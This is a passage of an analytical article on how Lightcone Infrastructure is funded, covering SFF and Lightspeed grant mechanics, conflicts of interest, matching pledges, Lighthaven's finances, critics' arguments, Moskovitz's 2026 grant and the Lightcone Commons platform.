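In SFF's turn-taking system, an evaluator can save money if someone else funds a shared favourite first. Lightspeed's method was meant to deal with this incentive to wait by having every evaluator who wanted a grant help pay for it. Each of its roughly five evaluators first allocated a budget as if nobody else were giving. When several had funded the same dollar of an applicant's request, the software split the cost between them. If four evaluators each gave an applicant the same $1,000, the applicant got $1,000 and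 each evaluator got $750 back to allocate elsewhere. The software repeated this until there was little left to refund.

Lightcone depended on Tallinn for money while helping to design how he gave money away, and for one round it also chose evaluators in consultation with the funders. These roles could conflict, because a recipient in that position could favour itself or its friends, or design rules that suit organisations like its own. There is no sign that Lightcone rigged the software, and a crude attempt would have been risky because the Recommenders review the results together.

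There were some safeguards. Lightspeed never held the money it recommended granting, and after seeing the evaluations, the funders could change how much each evaluator directed or withdraw completely. Habryka wasn't comfortable applying to a fund that Lightcone ran. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) published the two rounds' results side by side, showing $0 for Lightcone from Lightspeed. Lightcone's grant that half-year came entirely from SFF, under conflict-of-interest rules that guard well against Lightcone simply paying itself.

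They do less about indirect effects. SFF set its amounts after Lightspeed had finished and took Lightspeed's grants into account, so that applicants to both wouldn't get too much. This could leave more SFF money for Lightcone, because applicants that Lightspeed had already funded needed less. But Tallinn was paying for both rounds, and SFF's recommendations came in at the low end of its forecast, so Lightspeed may equally have reduced the total that Lightcone was competing for. The published figures can't show which effect was larger.

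Conflicts of interest involving friends and colleagues are harder to handle than Lightcone's own application. Lightspeed recommended $197,659 for the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker where Habryka worked as a fund manager for 10% to 20% of his time. The evaluators made the recommendations, so he may have had no part in that decision. Lightcone has never applied to the Long-Term Future Fund because Habryka's job there would make its application too awkward to judge.

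## Matching pledges and a second large donor, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 SFF's evaluators recommended $1,311,000 for Lightcone, about two and a half times the figure from the main 2024 round. Roughly half of the 2025 amount depended on what other people gave.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund divided its Recommenders into three tracks in 2025, and nearly all of Lightcone's 2025 funding came from one of them. Recommenders on the Main Track allotted Lightcone $1,245,000, those on the Freedom Track $26,000 and those on the Fairness Track nothing. The simulated average of all the Recommenders added $40,000, which was 3% of Lightcone's total, compared with about 10% for the whole round. In 2024 the two shares had been equal. Lightcone's support was therefore larger in 2025 but less widely shared among the Recommenders.

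Two of the six Main Track Recommenders stayed anonymous. The others were Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares of MIRI, the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Nathan Labenz, who had interviewed Tallinn. Lightcone also worked that year on the website and marketing for Soares and Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. SFF's conflict rules may have excluded Soares from the decision to fund Lightcone. If about half the recommenders had to recuse themselves, as Habryka says usually happens, about three people chose the $1,245,000.

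### What the pledge was worth

SFF has published two breakdowns of the money. Its announcement lists a Matching Pledge of $500,000, which leaves $811,000 outright, while its running list of grants shows a pledge of $650,000 and $661,000 outright. The $150,000 difference equals the Speculation Grant that SFF had awarded Lightcone before the round ended. According to the announcement, $880,000 of that year's Speculation Grants were pledges, and Lightcone's was almost certainly one of them. MIRI's pledge likewise rises from $1,392,000 in the announcement to $1,607,000 in the running list, a difference equal to its $215,000 Speculation Grant.

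Lightcone's appeal to donors at the end of 2025 is consistent with the larger figure. Lightcone had asked for the lowest matching rate, 25 cents of Tallinn's money for each outside dollar, so it needed $2.6 million in donations to claim all $650,000. Tallinn was also holding back half of what SFF recommended, to recover the $1.29 million he had advanced for the FTX settlement. Lightcone therefore told donors that SFF would add 12.5% to their gifts, up to $325,000.

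A $100 donation thus brought in $12.50 of new cash and took another $12.50 off the advance. That reduction has some value to Lightcone, because Tallinn will pay in full once he has recovered the advance. Habryka expected him to be very close to recovering it if the fundraiser met its target. This looks optimistic given the published figures, because half of $1,311,000 is $655,500, only about half of the advance. Tallinn would need to have withheld a good deal from other recommendations too.

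### What donations paid for in 2025

Lightcone used $3.1 million of donations in 2025. About $1.7 million (55%) went to LessWrong and Lightcone's other projects. The rest went to the Lighthaven campus, where $400,000 covered a shortfall and $1 million paid loan interest that Lightcone had put off from 2024.

The campus itself was doing well. Lighthaven's revenue rose from about $1.8 million in 2024 to $3.2 million in 2025. Its expenses were $3.6 million, including $1 million of interest for that year and about $300,000 of property tax, which Lightcone hopes to get back through a charity exemption. Without the loan, Lighthaven would have made $600,000. The next year looked harder because MATS, a research training programme that had brought in about $1.2 million, was moving to its own space.

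Lightcone owed $2 million of interest in 2025, counting both the overdue payment and the current one. Tallinn's recommendation for the year was worth at most $1,311,000. If he withheld half, Lightcone would receive no more than $655,500 in cash, at least $1.3 million less than it owed its lender. Some of the interest returned money to its source, since Habryka credited extra money from SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund, another grantmaker, with helping Lightcone make the overdue payment. Tallinn did not necessarily come out ahead, because he had about $20 million tied up in the property.

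Lightcone began its next fundraiser with less than a month of cash. It wanted $3 million and needed about $2 million to carry on as before. With only $1.4 million, it would have mortgaged the building it owned next to Lighthaven, which would have cost about $70,000 a year in interest and perhaps $30,000 to $50,000 in lost income. With less than that, Habryka expected to shut Lightcone down and start selling Lighthaven. He promised to find a good home for LessWrong's content but didn't expect to run the site himself on a much smaller budget.

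By early June 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155 raised, just above the closure line. The actual total may have been higher, since donors could also give through European charities or arrange transfers directly. If all $1,457,155 counted towards the pledge, it would have unlocked about $364,000 at the full rate, or $182,000 after Tallinn's deduction.

### The case against donating

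Mikhail Samin, who published a list of reasons against donating to Lightcone, objected that running LessWrong costs much less than Lightcone spends. He is right according to the accounts. Habryka has put the forum's cost at more than $1 million a year, while Lightcone spent over $5 million in 2025, including Lighthaven's costs. A donor who cared only about the forum was also funding the campus, its interest payments and the staff's other projects.

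Some of that other work had little to do with LessWrong. Lightcone designed the website for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how advanced AI might arrive, and charged about $100,000, less than the cost of its staff time. Habryka claims around 30% of the credit for the project's impact, while the *AI 2027* team puts Lightcone's share closer to 15%. Lightcone also built a site for *Deciding to Win*, a report on reforming the US Democratic Party. The report's team paid market rates, so donors probably didn't subsidise the work, but it took up staff time. Habryka called it a weird project for Lightcone.

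Habryka justifies LessWrong's cost by saying that the site needs continuous work. Submissions more than tripled in 2025, many of them written by AI systems against the site's rules, and Lightcone built new moderation tools that cut the time spent on submissions by about 40%. It also spent eight staff-months rebuilding the site's code, which some of his staff disputed. Most of Lightcone's costs are salaries, which he sets at roughly 70% of what he thinks people could earn in industry. One reader had calculated that the previous year's payroll came to about $230,000 each for six people, and suggested halving it while the organisation was struggling to survive.

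These replies justify having a team, but they don't show that a bigger budget would improve the forum. Eli Rose, who evaluated Lightcone at Open Philanthropy, thought LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum had been strongly positive for AI safety. He also thought each extra dollar might matter much less than the average one, because users write most of the content. He guessed that returns fell off perhaps three to ten times more steeply than for many other grantees, but called that range very made-up. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave $3,000 because he used the site and thought it fair to contribute. He thought money beyond what Lightcone needed to avoid major cuts would probably do more good elsewhere.

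Habryka also argues that the campus contributes to the forum. The first direct evidence for this came in November 2025, when 41 writers came to Lighthaven for Inkhaven, a residency that required them to publish something every day. They wrote about 212 of the 748 posts on LessWrong that month. Their posts averaged 50 points in readers' votes, against 28 for everyone else's, and included 11 of the top 20. Habryka put the net cost at around $50,000, mostly from events Lighthaven couldn't host. That is cheap for so much popular writing, but the votes came from the same community, some residents would have posted anyway, and one good month is little evidence of whether they will keep writing.

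Samin's other objections concern conduct. He wrote that Lightcone can use its resources in ways the community wouldn't endorse, that he knew people who regretted donating, and that Habryka puts personal conflicts above shared goals. Habryka quoted this criticism in his appeal, alongside the endorsements, and asked readers to add assessments he had missed. That is evidence of his openness, but it doesn't answer the criticism. Another donor, who gave $10,000, had found Lightcone's standards of honesty and integrity perhaps the highest in the field. The two may have dealt with Habryka over different things, and people who think well of him are the most likely to donate and say so.

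Another critic had nearly the opposite complaint from Samin's. He would happily have recommended Lighthaven, but he doubted that LessWrong was better than a scattering of independent blogs and thought its voting system encouraged groupthink. He wanted Lightcone to split into separate organisations so that people could fund the parts they believed in. Such a split would matter less to Tallinn than to most donors, because he already supports the campus separately through the loan.

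### Moskovitz returns

In 2026 Lightcone got the largest recommendation in the main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), and most of it came from Dustin Moskovitz. SFF lists $3,011,000 from Moskovitz, and $178,000 outright plus a $493,000 pledge from Tallinn. Moskovitz's share was one and a half times what Lightcone had said it needed for a year.

The whole round came to $63.64 million, compared with a forecast of $14 million to $28 million. When the Survival and Flourishing Fund invited applications, it named only Tallinn as the funder, so Moskovitz presumably joined later. The listed grants total about $34.1 million from Tallinn and $29.0 million from Moskovitz. Lightcone's share was 2% of Tallinn's money and 10% of Moskovitz's.

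Tallinn's total was almost the same as in 2025, but his recommendation for Lightcone fell by half. This could mean that the Recommenders he trusted had become less enthusiastic about Lightcone. It could just as easily be a result of Moskovitz's grant, since each further dollar counts for less in the S-Process as an applicant's needs are met. SFF's list gives no reason for the split, but the two men clearly didn't use a fixed ratio. A company called Oath Technologies got $2,732,000 from Tallinn and $243,000 from Moskovitz, while a research group called Dovetail got $19,000 from Tallinn and $1,000,000 from Moskovitz.

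Moskovitz's reasons for coming back are also unclear. As late as the end of 2025, Habryka believed that Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, still had some kind of blacklist against Lightcone, and he expected it to last through 2026. He had attributed the earlier withdrawal mainly to Moskovitz's concern for his reputation. That explanation now looks incomplete, because a donor avoiding any association with Lightcone would be unlikely to put his name beside its $3 million grant on a public list. Moskovitz had said in 2024 that he was limited partly by attention and conviction, and that he wanted other people to take charge of areas he didn't feel strongly about, which SFF's evaluators would partly do.

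He was also giving more in general. Early in 2026 he gave $10 million to MIRI, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). The forum discussion *Eric Dalva's quick takes* includes a report that Moskovitz was "surging budgets in 2026 across all categories". A larger budget could explain why he funded more groups, but wouldn't by itself explain why Lightcone got more from him than any other applicant in the round.

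The size of the round also affects how well the grant reflects Lightcone's merits. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that he and the other Recommenders faced more than 200 applications even after a first filter, with a nominal 30 hours to assess them, or about nine minutes each. He spent more than that, sometimes several times more, and still felt the process was breaking down. He also thought the opportunities were much better than before and would have gladly seen far more money go to his choices. A well-known applicant like Lightcone probably suffers less than a newcomer when evaluators are this short of time.

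### Lightcone Commons

In July 2026 Habryka launched Lightcone Commons, a grant platform on which donors can see the same applications, choose evaluators to follow and share the cost of grants. Tallinn and Moskovitz were among its tentative funders. Tallinn offered $10 million for the first round if other funders put in another $10 million. Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million, and $10 million over the first year if the round went well. Habryka expected a round every three months, with the first recommendations due around 23 October.

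Each funder ranks projects, evaluators or both in the order they would fund them, and the software splits shared costs in proportion to the funders' budgets. If one funder has $10 million and another has $5 million, and both want a project to get its first $90,000, the first pays $60,000 and the second pays $30,000. If the second is willing to bring the project's total to $120,000, that funder pays the last $30,000 alone. This reduces the incentive to wait for someone else to pay, as did Lightspeed Grants, Lightcone's 2023 round.

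Habryka dropped several features of SFF's process. Applicants don't need a Speculation Grant to compete on equal terms, and evaluators can ignore applications outside their expertise. Matching Pledges no longer get an automatic boost from the software, although Lightcone benefited from that boost in 2025. Evaluators instead have to judge whether a promised match would bring in new money.

Lightcone Commons could also change how Lightcone supports itself. It charges funders a 3% platform fee, and evaluators get another 2% of the money given on their advice. At the full rate, a $20 million round would bring Lightcone $600,000. Four such rounds a year would bring in $2.4 million, more than the roughly $2 million it needed from donors in 2026 to carry on as before. Lightcone would keep less than that after expenses, since large funders pay lower fees and it has to handle the checks, contracts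 and payments. Tallinn's $10 million would produce at most $300,000 in platform fees. Those fees would be payment for a service, not donations, but they would make Lightcone depend on him in another way.

Habryka now runs the platform, selects most of the evaluators and is one himself. His staff also give each application a first rating, and one reader asked whether this would steer money towards projects they prefer. The main safeguard is that the donors can read most of the evaluations before committing any money, bring in their own evaluators, ignore Habryka's advice or leave. This protects Tallinn and Moskovitz better than it protects an applicant whom Lightcone's staff dislike, though any evaluator can still recommend that applicant.

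### Tallinn's total so far

SFF's list gives the following totals for Tallinn's general support of LessWrong and Lightcone, including the 2026 main round:

| Period | Outright | Matching Pledges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 to 2021 | $1,545,000 | – |
| 2022 to 2024 | $5,376,500 | – |
| 2025 and 2026 | $839,000 | $1,143,000 |
| Total | $7,760,500 | $1,143,000 |

SFF's own charitable account, which Tallinn's donations funded, paid $550,000 in the early rounds. Including that money brings the outright total to $8,310,500. Adding the $200,000 grant for work on chip controls, a separate research project, raises it to $8,510,500. If Lightcone also earned both pledges in full, the broadest total would be $9,653,500.

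Lightcone will probably receive less than these sums. The 2024 figure very likely includes the FTX settlement money, most of which Tallinn is recovering from later recommendations, so adding the sums counts some dollars twice. If he withholds half of the outright money for 2025 and 2026, the $7,760,500 falls by $419,500 to $7,341,000. He would also withhold half of any pledge payments.

The table leaves out grants that Lightcone receives only on behalf of others, such as the $1,197,000 for AI Lab Watch and three other recipients in 2025. In 2026 Tallinn's part of these grants was $170,000, with $100,000 for a project called GD Research and $70,000 for Missing Measures. Many fiscal sponsors charge a fee of 6% to 12%, but Lightcone said in late 2025 that it charged nothing. These grants therefore gave it more paperwork without increasing its budget.
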